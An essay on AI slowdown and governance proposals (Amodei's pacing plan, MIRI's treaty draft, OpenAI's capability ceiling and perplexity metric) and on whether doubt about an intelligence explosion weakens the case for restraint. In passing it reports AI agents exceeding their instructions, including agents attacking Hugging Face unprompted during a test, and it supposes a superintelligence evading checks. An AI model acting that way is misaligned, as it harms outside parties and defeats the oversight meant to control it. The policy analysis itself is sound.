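In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk. No major laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

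Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the request made little sense at the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent, so he compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about research on the models themselves, but a weaker one about laws, inspection methods and agreements between countries, which take years to work out and did not have to wait for better models.

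OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed that the leading developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year. It also called for an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect any project above a certain size. OpenAI thought tracking computing power and electricity might make this workable.

The Future of Life Institute went further in October 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. Unlike the 2023 letter, the statement set no period after which work could resume.

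A month later, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty that spelled out what such a ban would require. The United States and China would lead a group of countries in banning any training run above $10^{24}$ operations, about a twentieth of what outsiders estimate GPT-4 needed. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them where inspectors could monitor them. An unmonitored set of 16 chips, running at 40% of top speed, would need about five years to reach the training limit. The draft also bans research that could lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify, since better algorithms could otherwise let developers get around the limits. This may be the hardest part to accept, because it would restrict what computer scientists can study. The researchers acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not exist.

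Amodei wants something milder. He uses the phrase "pacing the frontier", which was also the title of an open letter in July 2026.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

Amodei published his first essay on 12 September 2026 and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. Milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of more capable agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

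Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would let independent evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He noted that some forms of cooperation between companies raise legal difficulties and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

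Pacing would let companies keep training models while giving them time to make each one safe, and outsiders time to confirm that they had done so. Amodei thinks researchers can learn so much from present models that even an extra year or two, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose great benefits, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be built safely or how he would notice that he was wrong. Mowshowitz also asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country, which is a good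 question because only the first of Amodei's three reasons depends on what rivals do.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, disagrees about how much time safety needs. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he writes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

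According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei himself says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A slowdown of a year or two would use up that lead unless something slowed China as well. To do that, he wants tighter controls on sales of chips and chipmaking machines to China and better protection against model theft, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. His plan depends on those controls working, whereas Lifland's requires China to agree to a deal.

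### Five principles and Anthropic's first steps

The second essay, of 30 November, is mainly about legislation. Amodei wants Congress to pass a law with at least five elements, which Mynavi News summarises:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they sell it, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test and audit models, and the authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
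3. Independent evaluators would get access similar to an employee's.
4. For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve future models. An agency could lengthen this wait.
5. The authorities could block the training or use of a model that reached a set level of capability without matching safeguards.

Several of these rules would apply before a model goes on sale, so they would also cover a company that used its best model only to build the next one.

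For the fifth principle, Amodei also considered capping the computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), he prefers capability thresholds set by a regulator. Lifland prefers the cap. An inspector can check a cap by counting chips and hours, whereas deciding whether safeguards match a model's capability takes judgement, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes. However, a cap would restrict careful companies as much as careless ones.

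Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, which leaked in October, was less ambitious. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, who said the bill was meant to let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a dangerous model, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment. He promised to make clearer that states would keep an important role. He also said the ideas in Amodei's first essay were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law.

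Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan without waiting for a law. It delayed the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is meant to give it time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are following. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and paused the general release of new frontier models.

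The company is also testing a shorter version of the proposed wait. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use the model during that time.

### How much time a wait would gain

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's reaction from running away. In Ord's terms, a legally required wait would set a minimum generation time, which would rule out infinite growth but still allow very fast growth.

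The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose an AI system takes 60 days to help build its successor, and that each successor is 1.5 times as capable. If a wait of $w$ days follows each cycle, capability after a year has multiplied by

$$1.5^{\,365/(60+w)}$$

| Wait after each cycle | Growth in one year | Time to grow about 12-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12 times | 12 months |
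| 14 days | 7.4 times | 15 months |
| 60 days | 3.4 times | 24 months |
| 90 days | 2.7 times | 30 months |

A 90-day wait looks very powerful here only because the illustration assumes that each cycle brings the same gain, every company obeys, and all work on more capable models stops during the wait. Amodei's rule would not stop that work. Researchers could carry on with the previous model and plan what to do with the new one once the wait ended.

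Suppose instead that work continues at half its usual speed during a 90-day wait. Capability then grows 5.6-fold in a year rather than 2.7-fold. At 80% of the usual speed, it grows 8.8-fold, and most of the rule's benefit is lost. The rule therefore delays progress most when the newest model is much better at research than the one before. This is useful because people most need time to study a model after a large jump.

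Lifland's modelling gives much shorter delays than the table does. He assumes the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which he calls generous.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

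He estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Smaller experiments continue during the delay, so Anthropic will still learn much of what it would have learned. The estimates are middle values from wide ranges, and they come from a group that expects fast AI progress. Even so, they suggest that the delay matters more for the security work done during it than for the time it adds.

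Companies could also make the required wait less effective by changing how they develop models. If the rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", a company might improve its models in many small steps that each fall below the threshold. Or it might combine its improvements into fewer, larger jumps, which would make tests on the previous model less informative about the next.

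A limit on using AI for research might also affect companies differently. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. But Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes his company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation. If both are right, such a limit would slow Anthropic more than OpenAI, and a cap on computing power might be more even-handed.

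### OpenAI's ceiling

In September 2026, after several incidents in which its agents had exceeded their instructions, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It also dropped the release of a successor to GPT-6 Astra that had done worse than Astra in safety tests. The company says the pause significantly hurt its competitive position, and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

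A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI). They proposed limits on how intelligent a superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They also want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first test would concern monitorability, or how well people can see what a model is doing.

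Altman and Brockman give a different reason from Amodei's, arguing that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. On this view, solving alignment would not be enough to justify building the most capable system possible. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it. Joy had described a similar danger, in which people come to depend on machines whose decisions they can no longer follow.

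But they do not say how far ahead of people AI may get, what role governments would have, or what would happen to a company that broke the limit. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the plan "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

One detail they do offer is a way to measure progress. On 22 November, Pachocki had proposed that developers promise not to cross common limits until they could monitor AI better, and that they define these limits partly by perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next in a text. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that really did come $i$th, its log-perplexity over $N$ tokens is

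$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

A lower score means better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives scores that OpenAI measured on its own internal code. The last column converts each score into the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token.

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it | Probability given to the right token |
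|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| 0.76 | A model that began to settle open problems in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further powerful abilities that Pachocki expects but cannot specify | 50 to 51% |

Developers can train a model for a particular benchmark until its score exaggerates its ability, and they soon need a harder one. According to Qubit's *Az OpenAI közös felső határt szabna a mesterséges intelligencia fejlettségének* (2026), Pachocki thinks perplexity is hard to inflate this way and easy to measure without outside evaluators.

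Using the score as a ceiling would change companies' incentives, however. They want the best possible score when advertising a model, but they would want a worse one if they needed permission to continue. They would then have no reason to train on the test, but could worsen their score by choosing harder text to predict.

Pachocki himself lists several other weaknesses. Companies measure perplexity on different text, so their scores are not comparable. The scores of GPT-4 and the model that settled open problems differ by only 0.15, and switching from computer code to novels could easily change a score by more than that. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Most seriously, much of the training that follows pretraining, including teaching a model to reason step by step, makes the model more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company that had reached the ceiling could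 therefore keep improving its model with no change in its score. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measurements for this reason, but the ceiling would then depend heavily on those other measurements.

Perplexity also has no useful human reference point. In 2022 researchers found that people are worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3. AI passed people on this measure years ago, so perplexity cannot be used to judge how far a superintelligence would exceed them in planning or science. It can be used to rank models if all are tested on the same text. Infobae's *OpenAI propuso que las grandes empresas de IA acuerden límites comunes* (2026) notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a starting date, and found no public response from other laboratories.

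### What an inspector would have to see

The proposals differ a great deal in how easily outsiders could check them.

| Rule | What an inspector would need | Could someone check from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| No very large training runs | Locations of chips, electricity use, and what the chips are doing | Partly |
| A cap on computing power for research | Records that separate research from serving customers | Hardly |
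| A 60-to-90-day wait | Records of which model staff used, and for what | No |
| Capability thresholds | Tests of models the company has not released | No |
| A perplexity limit | The same hidden text, run on every company's newest model | No |

Computing power is the best place to start. The most advanced AI chips come almost entirely from factories in Taiwan that depend on machines from a single Dutch company, so governments could record who buys the chips and where they go. These records would show which companies had enough chips to break a rule, but not what they were using them for. Violations of the waiting period would be even harder to detect, because a company could break it without any extra chips.

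Amodei proposes embedding evaluators inside AI companies, much as regulators place supervisors inside banks, and calls this the key step for verification. An evaluator with real access could read the training schedule and see which model had written a piece of research code. METR's stay at Anthropic was an early example, although Anthropic then removed much of the most informative evidence from the published report. Mowshowitz thinks the companies are not yet giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Redacting a report is less serious than denying access, because an evaluator who has seen the evidence can still warn that something is wrong without saying exactly what. But the public then has to trust the evaluator, and the evaluator needs a regulator who will act on the warning.

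Without such access, even the restraint that companies announce is hard to confirm. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as safety work during its 14-day wait, and the line isn't always clear. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, but also more useful for building the next one. There is some outside evidence for the delay, because Anthropic mentioned it in October in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement could have legal consequences. But it released new versions of two models on 9 November, so investors and customers could see few signs that it was slowing down.

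Other companies have not said that they are slowing down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its product leaders said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. This doesn't prove that Google is accelerating, because releases are a poor measure of research speed, as Anthropic's own November releases show. But it shows why companies that hold back want common rules. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly supported Amodei's first essay. Musk added, however, that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model may prevent criminals from misusing it, but it does not slow a feedback loop inside the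 company.

### What governments have done

In autumn 2026 the White House and several leading AI companies signed an accord on superintelligence. Amodei says it advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law. It could still be useful if companies publish what they do under it, because a later law could then require practices that already exist.

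President Trump has rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Qubit considers federal regulation hopeless while Trump is president, but reports that the midterm elections strengthened AI's critics and that several bills to slow or pause development are circulating. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further than Amodei proposes and permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

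A permanent national ban would avoid some of the difficult judgements in Amodei's plan, since nobody would have to decide when safeguards were good enough. It would still need a definition of superintelligence that a company could apply to a system before building it. Unless other countries joined, the ban would bind only today's leading companies.

In September the American government agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, but this falls far short of a joint limit. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the United States dominant. His support for chip controls makes that easy to believe in Beijing. This is a problem for his plan, because the controls that would protect the American lead during a slowdown also give China a reason to doubt that the slowdown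 is about safety.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963. Within months they agreed to ban nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where each could largely detect the other's tests from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections, and did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972. If AI follows the same pattern, an agreement on the largest training runs could come well before one on how companies use AI in their own research.

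## Does doubt about the Singularity weaken the case for restraint?

Many proposals to restrain AI aim to prevent an intelligence explosion or make one safer. Even if an explosion is unlikely, as Thorstad and Naam argue, these proposals might still be justified, since people often take precautions against things that probably won't happen. How much doubt matters depends on the downsides of restraint, how well it works, and whether it also prevents harms that don't require an explosion.

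### A simple test

Let $p$ be the chance of an explosion, and $d$ the number of percentage points by which restraint would lower the chance of catastrophe if one occurred. Let $L$ be the loss in a catastrophe and $C$ the cost of delay. Restraint is worth its cost if

$$p \times d \times L > C$$

The table shows the highest cost worth paying. The lives assume that a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive.

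| Chance of an explosion | Highest cost if d is 10% | The same in lives | Highest cost if d is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% of L | 400 million | 0.5% of L |
| 5% | 0.5% of L | 40 million | 0.05% of L |
| 0.5% | 0.05% of L | 4 million | 0.005% of L |

Doubt weakens the case for restraint, because lowering the probability of a Singularity from 50% to 0.5% divides the acceptable sacrifice by 100. Doubt about whether restraint works matters just as much. Someone who is certain that an explosion is coming, but expects a treaty to lower the risk by only 0.1 points, should sacrifice less for the treaty than someone in the middle row with a $d$ of 10%.

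The cost of delay also depends partly on $p$. Bostrom counts the people who would die waiting for superintelligence to cure them, but delay costs those lives only if superintelligence would have come. Let $B$ be the benefits of an explosion that people lose by waiting, and $C_0$ all the other costs. The test becomes

$$p\,(dL - B) > C_0$$

About 62 million people die each year. Even if an explosion would have saved all of them, lowering the risk by 10 points would be worth almost 13 years of such deaths, whether $p$ is 50% or 0.5%. A sceptic who discounts the disaster must also discount the cures a Singularity might bring. She can still object that restraint would delay the benefits of ordinary AI, which belong in $C_0$ and outweigh the danger if $p$ is low enough.

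### Thorstad's conclusions for policy

Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis has helped to shift charitable money from global health and development towards preventing an AI catastrophe. He suggests paying more attention to problems with better evidence, such as biased systems, decisions nobody can explain and disrupted job markets. Doubt also makes some other policies less urgent, such as windfall clauses, which would require AI companies to share profits above a set level. He thinks that if a Singularity were near, governments should make enormous efforts to get these clauses adopted, and that otherwise the clauses are still important but can wait longer.

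He claims only that without a Singularity, people who fear an existential catastrophe have more to prove, not that AI would be harmless. Slower progress would give rivals time to compete with a powerful system and everyone else time to react. Less powerful machines might be unable to destroy humanity, since even someone who tried to do so with every nuclear weapon would probably fail. If the danger is distant, later generations will know more about it and have more money to deal with it. Today's safety methods might also be useless for future systems, just as methods designed for rule-based programs are of little use for neural networks.

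The argument from distance looks weaker than when Thorstad published it in 2024, because AI agents have since attacked outside companies and begun to speed up research. The nuclear comparison sets a very high standard, since a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity might not be existential, but preventing it would still justify a great deal of restraint. Thorstad is right that time to react would make people safer, but reacting may mean restraining AI, so the time helps only if people are willing to restrain it.

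In *Summary*, an outline of Thorstad's paper for the Global Priorities Institute, Harris notes that doubt about the Singularity reduces concern only to the extent that the concern rests on Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument. Some people fear AI for other reasons.

Williams thinks that none of the sceptics has a knockdown argument, so the chance that they are wrong should weigh heavily on collective decisions. Suppose a sceptic's argument implies that an explosion has a 0.5% chance. She is 90% sure of the argument, and without it she would put the chance at 50%. Her overall estimate should then be

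$$0.9 \times 0.5\% + 0.1 \times 50\% \approx 5.5\%$$

Nearly all of this comes from the possibility that her argument is wrong. To get below 1%, she would have to be about 99% sure that her argument is right.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Some critics reject the multiplication itself. If $L$ includes everyone who might ever live, it can be so large that almost any sacrifice passes the test. With $10^{20}$ future lives at stake, a one-in-a-billion chance of an explosion and a $d$ of 1% would justify sacrificing nearly a billion lives today.

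Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) warns that a dogmatic longtermist, who gives the far future the most weight, would accept such sacrifices. It calls the hype about extinction "a misguided bet with our future". *Red teaming existential risk from AI* would dismiss low-confidence, long-range forecasts, and asks how much individual liberty people should give up because of them. It also argues that existential risk distracts from harms people can already observe.

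These critics are right about one-in-a-billion chances, because with a large enough $L$ someone could also argue that a tiny chance of delay causing extinction makes delay unacceptable. But the objection has little force against the rows in the table, where $L$ includes only people now alive and $p$ is never below one in 200. People insure their houses against less likely fires. A survey cited in Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* found that the median AI researcher gave a 5 to 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. That makes a one-in-a-billion estimate hard to defend, even though a survey doesn't measure the risk itself. A rule against uncertain long-range forecasts would also exclude a forecast that AI will remain safe.

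Someone can give the worst case extra weight without letting it alone determine their decision. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) bases such a view on risk-avoidance. A risk-avoiding person might treat a 5% chance of the worst outcome as if it were 10%. That would double the sacrifice they could accept for the sake of restraint, but it would not justify unlimited sacrifice.

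### Sunstein and Gardiner on precaution

The precautionary principle is meant to guide decisions when $p$ is unknown. A mild version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection of the environment. Stronger versions require whoever creates a possible risk to prove that the risk is acceptable.

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) calls the strong form of the precautionary principle "literally paralyzing" because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. Nobody can prove that building superintelligence would be safe, or that pausing would be. During a pause, patients might die waiting for treatments, or a hostile country might take the lead. Sunstein's *Paralyzing Principle* still accepts that it makes sense to spend resources to prevent a small chance of disaster, as governments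 do when they guard against terrorism. His objection applies to people who count the risks of building AI and ignore the risks of stopping.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle in 2006, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes. It starts from a rule called maximin, which is to choose the option with the best worst case. As a general rule, maximin is too cautious. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin picks the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner would use it only under four conditions:

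1. Nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities.
2. The people deciding care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options they reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

With these conditions, Sunstein's objection that the principle rules out every option no longer applies, because the principle supports caution only when the cautious option has an acceptable worst case.

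Estimates of the danger from superintelligence range from almost zero to more than 99%, and extinction is unacceptable, so AI fits two of the conditions well. Thorstad's doubts mainly concern whether the threat is realistic. The philosopher David Resnik, whose version the encyclopedia also describes, distinguishes a plausible threat from a probable one. Good scientific arguments can make a threat plausible even to someone who thinks it almost certainly won't happen. Recursive self-improvement probably meets that standard, because AI already speeds up research and nobody has shown where the process will stop.

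The condition about gains is harder to meet, since many people care deeply about the cures that advanced AI might bring. A ban also can't guarantee an acceptable minimum if another country may ignore it. Gardiner's principle therefore supports narrow restraints more strongly than broad ones. A rule against letting AI systems design their successors without supervision would require people to give up much less than a ban on advanced AI would.

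*There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether Gardiner's principle matches people's intuitions even about environmental dangers, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation match those intuitions better. This is a reason to judge tests, waiting periods and other precautions separately rather than look for one rule that justifies them all.

### Smith's argument that slowing only postpones an explosion

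In November 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith argued on his blog Noahpinion that policy should not center on whether an intelligence explosion is coming. He reasons that if some level of capability is enough to start one, developers will reach it, and halving the speed of progress would only move the date from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Preventing an explosion would require a complete halt, which Smith doubts people could achieve, though he thinks they might manage a slowdown if frightened enough. He adds that safety research would fall behind as soon as an explosion started, and that the AI would then decide its own alignment.

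But a slowdown gives researchers more time before an explosion starts, when their work could still affect how it goes. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Two extra years would lower the risk to about 40%, and five would lower it to about 30%, so $d$ would be about 10 or 20 points. If safety work removed only a hundredth each year, five years would lower the risk by less than 3 points, and Smith would be nearly right. His argument therefore depends on safety research achieving very little.

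Extra time could also be useful outside AI companies. In his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Smith himself writes that slowing down might buy time to improve security around biological laboratories. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a good plan has to work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or much later, and he hasn't seen one that would make a 2027 arrival likely to go well. He reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

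Smith also assumes that restraint only makes the line of progress less steep, but some restraints would act on the feedback loop itself. A waiting period or a required human review of every new system would set a minimum length for each cycle.

Luuk simulated such checks. In a digital world, a highly intelligent researcher finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When 10 of the 100 useful hypotheses also required slow authorisation, the advantage fell to 2.8 times. However, a real superintelligence might evade the checks, which the simulated researcher could not do. The checks also last only as long as governments enforce them, so Smith may still be right about the long run.

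Smith also argues that steady progress may be just as dangerous as an explosion. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that no mathematician had solved, and people don't count that as an explosion. In his introduction to Naam's sceptical article, he wrote that the AI of 2040 would look godlike with or without one.

If so, doubting an explosion is a poor reason to relax. Smith also grants that pacing might let safety research catch up if progress is steady. So doubt about an explosion makes a slowdown seem less urgent but more likely to work.

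### Resilience or restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, to restrictions on who may build AI. They expect these restrictions to become harder to enforce as AI gets cheaper. Restrictions would also concentrate AI in a few companies, so one failure could affect a very large number of people. Fewer outsiders would be able to find flaws or build defences. If AI is a normal technology, a policy designed for superintelligence could therefore make people less safe. Resilience helps in either case. For example, an email filter that stops a fraudulent message works whether a person or an AI wrote it.

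Their position still requires rules. *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, a Vox article, summarises it as the view that society will adapt to AI as long as people research its safety and regulate it properly.

Resilience, like Kurzweil's defences against computer viruses, requires people to survive the early failures. So the choice between resilience and restriction depends on both $p$ and how bad a single failure could be.

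People can choose both restraint and adaptation. In *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, Gardiner (2004) answered critics who wanted to adapt to warming rather than cut emissions. He wrote that supporters of cuts generally wanted adaptation too, so the question was whether adaptation should be the only strategy. He added that it's easier to adapt to a gradual, predictable tax than to sudden disasters. Similarly, a company can plan around a 60-day wait more easily than a hospital can plan for an attack by someone else's AI agents.

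Resilience and restriction do conflict over whether companies should publish the weights of powerful models. Publishing them helps outsiders build defences, but nobody can take the weights back if the model turns out to be dangerous.

Luuk proposes restricting what AI systems may do and know, rather than who may build them or how intelligent they may be. A company could let an agent write software but require a person's approval before the software runs on other computers. It could also deny the agent access to dangerous instructions. These limits make sense at any level of intelligence, though they are weaker in purely digital work.

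### Sceptics who favour regulation

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long doubted that making language models larger will lead to human-level intelligence. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and in May that year told the US Senate that a government agency should review the safety of AI systems before companies release them widely. His doubts are part of his reason for wanting regulation, because doctors and voters may trust a system more than they should if it sounds confident but makes unpredictable mistakes.

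Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* rejects a ban but proposes that independent experts monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems. It compares this to the regulation of railways, aviation and recombinant DNA. Its main argument against a ban is that the same AI that could design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine against it. This shows that a ban would have a downside, but not that the vaccine would arrive in time.

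In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (2026), the historian Timothy Garton Ash also distinguishes AI disaster from extinction. He has no idea how likely extinction is, but is sure that the chance of some AI disaster is over 90%. He gives no calculation for that figure, although the 2026 attacks by AI agents make it easier to believe.

The next table sorts the main dangers by how much they depend on a Singularity.

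| Danger | What it requires | Restraints that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Biased or unreliable decisions | Present AI | Standards and audits |
| Agents that attack outside computers | Present AI | Limited permissions and incident reports |
| AI-designed pathogens | More capable AI, but no explosion | Tests before release and screening of DNA orders |
| Safety work falling behind AI research | A large speed-up | Waiting periods and pacing |
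| A single system overpowering humanity within weeks | Probably an explosion | A moratorium or a ban on superintelligence |

Someone who thinks an explosion is very unlikely has much less reason to support the measures in the bottom row, but only slightly less reason to support those in the first three. Smith, for example, doubts that the debate about an explosion is useful, yet he sees a substantial chance that AI-designed viruses will kill most people within a decade or two.

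The test can include these dangers too. Let $M$ be the loss in a lesser disaster, and $e$ the cut in its chance that restraint brings if there is no explosion. Restraint is then worth its cost if

$$p\,dL + (1-p)\,eM > C$$

If $M$ is a hundredth of $L$, and $d$ and $e$ are both 10%, the lesser disaster adds almost nothing when $p$ is 50%. When $p$ is 0.5%, the lesser disaster contributes about twice as much as the explosion. A sceptic should therefore choose restraints mainly for their effect on lesser disasters.

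Doubt is also a reason to prepare for a slowdown before deciding whether to have one. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, want the United States to take steps now that would cost little if the danger proves overblown but would make a later slowdown possible. Suppose an explosion has a 5% chance, $d$ is 10%, and slowing down costs 1% of $L$. Slowing down now fails the test because its expected benefit is only 0.5% of $L$. But suppose preparation costs 0.01% of $L$, and people slow down only if they see an explosion coming. If they always see it in time and there are no false alarms, the expected benefit is still 0.5% of $L$, but the expected cost falls to 0.06%. Preparing would be worthwhile even if they saw it in time in only a third of cases. It would be useless if the warning always came too late, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares do not want to wait for one.
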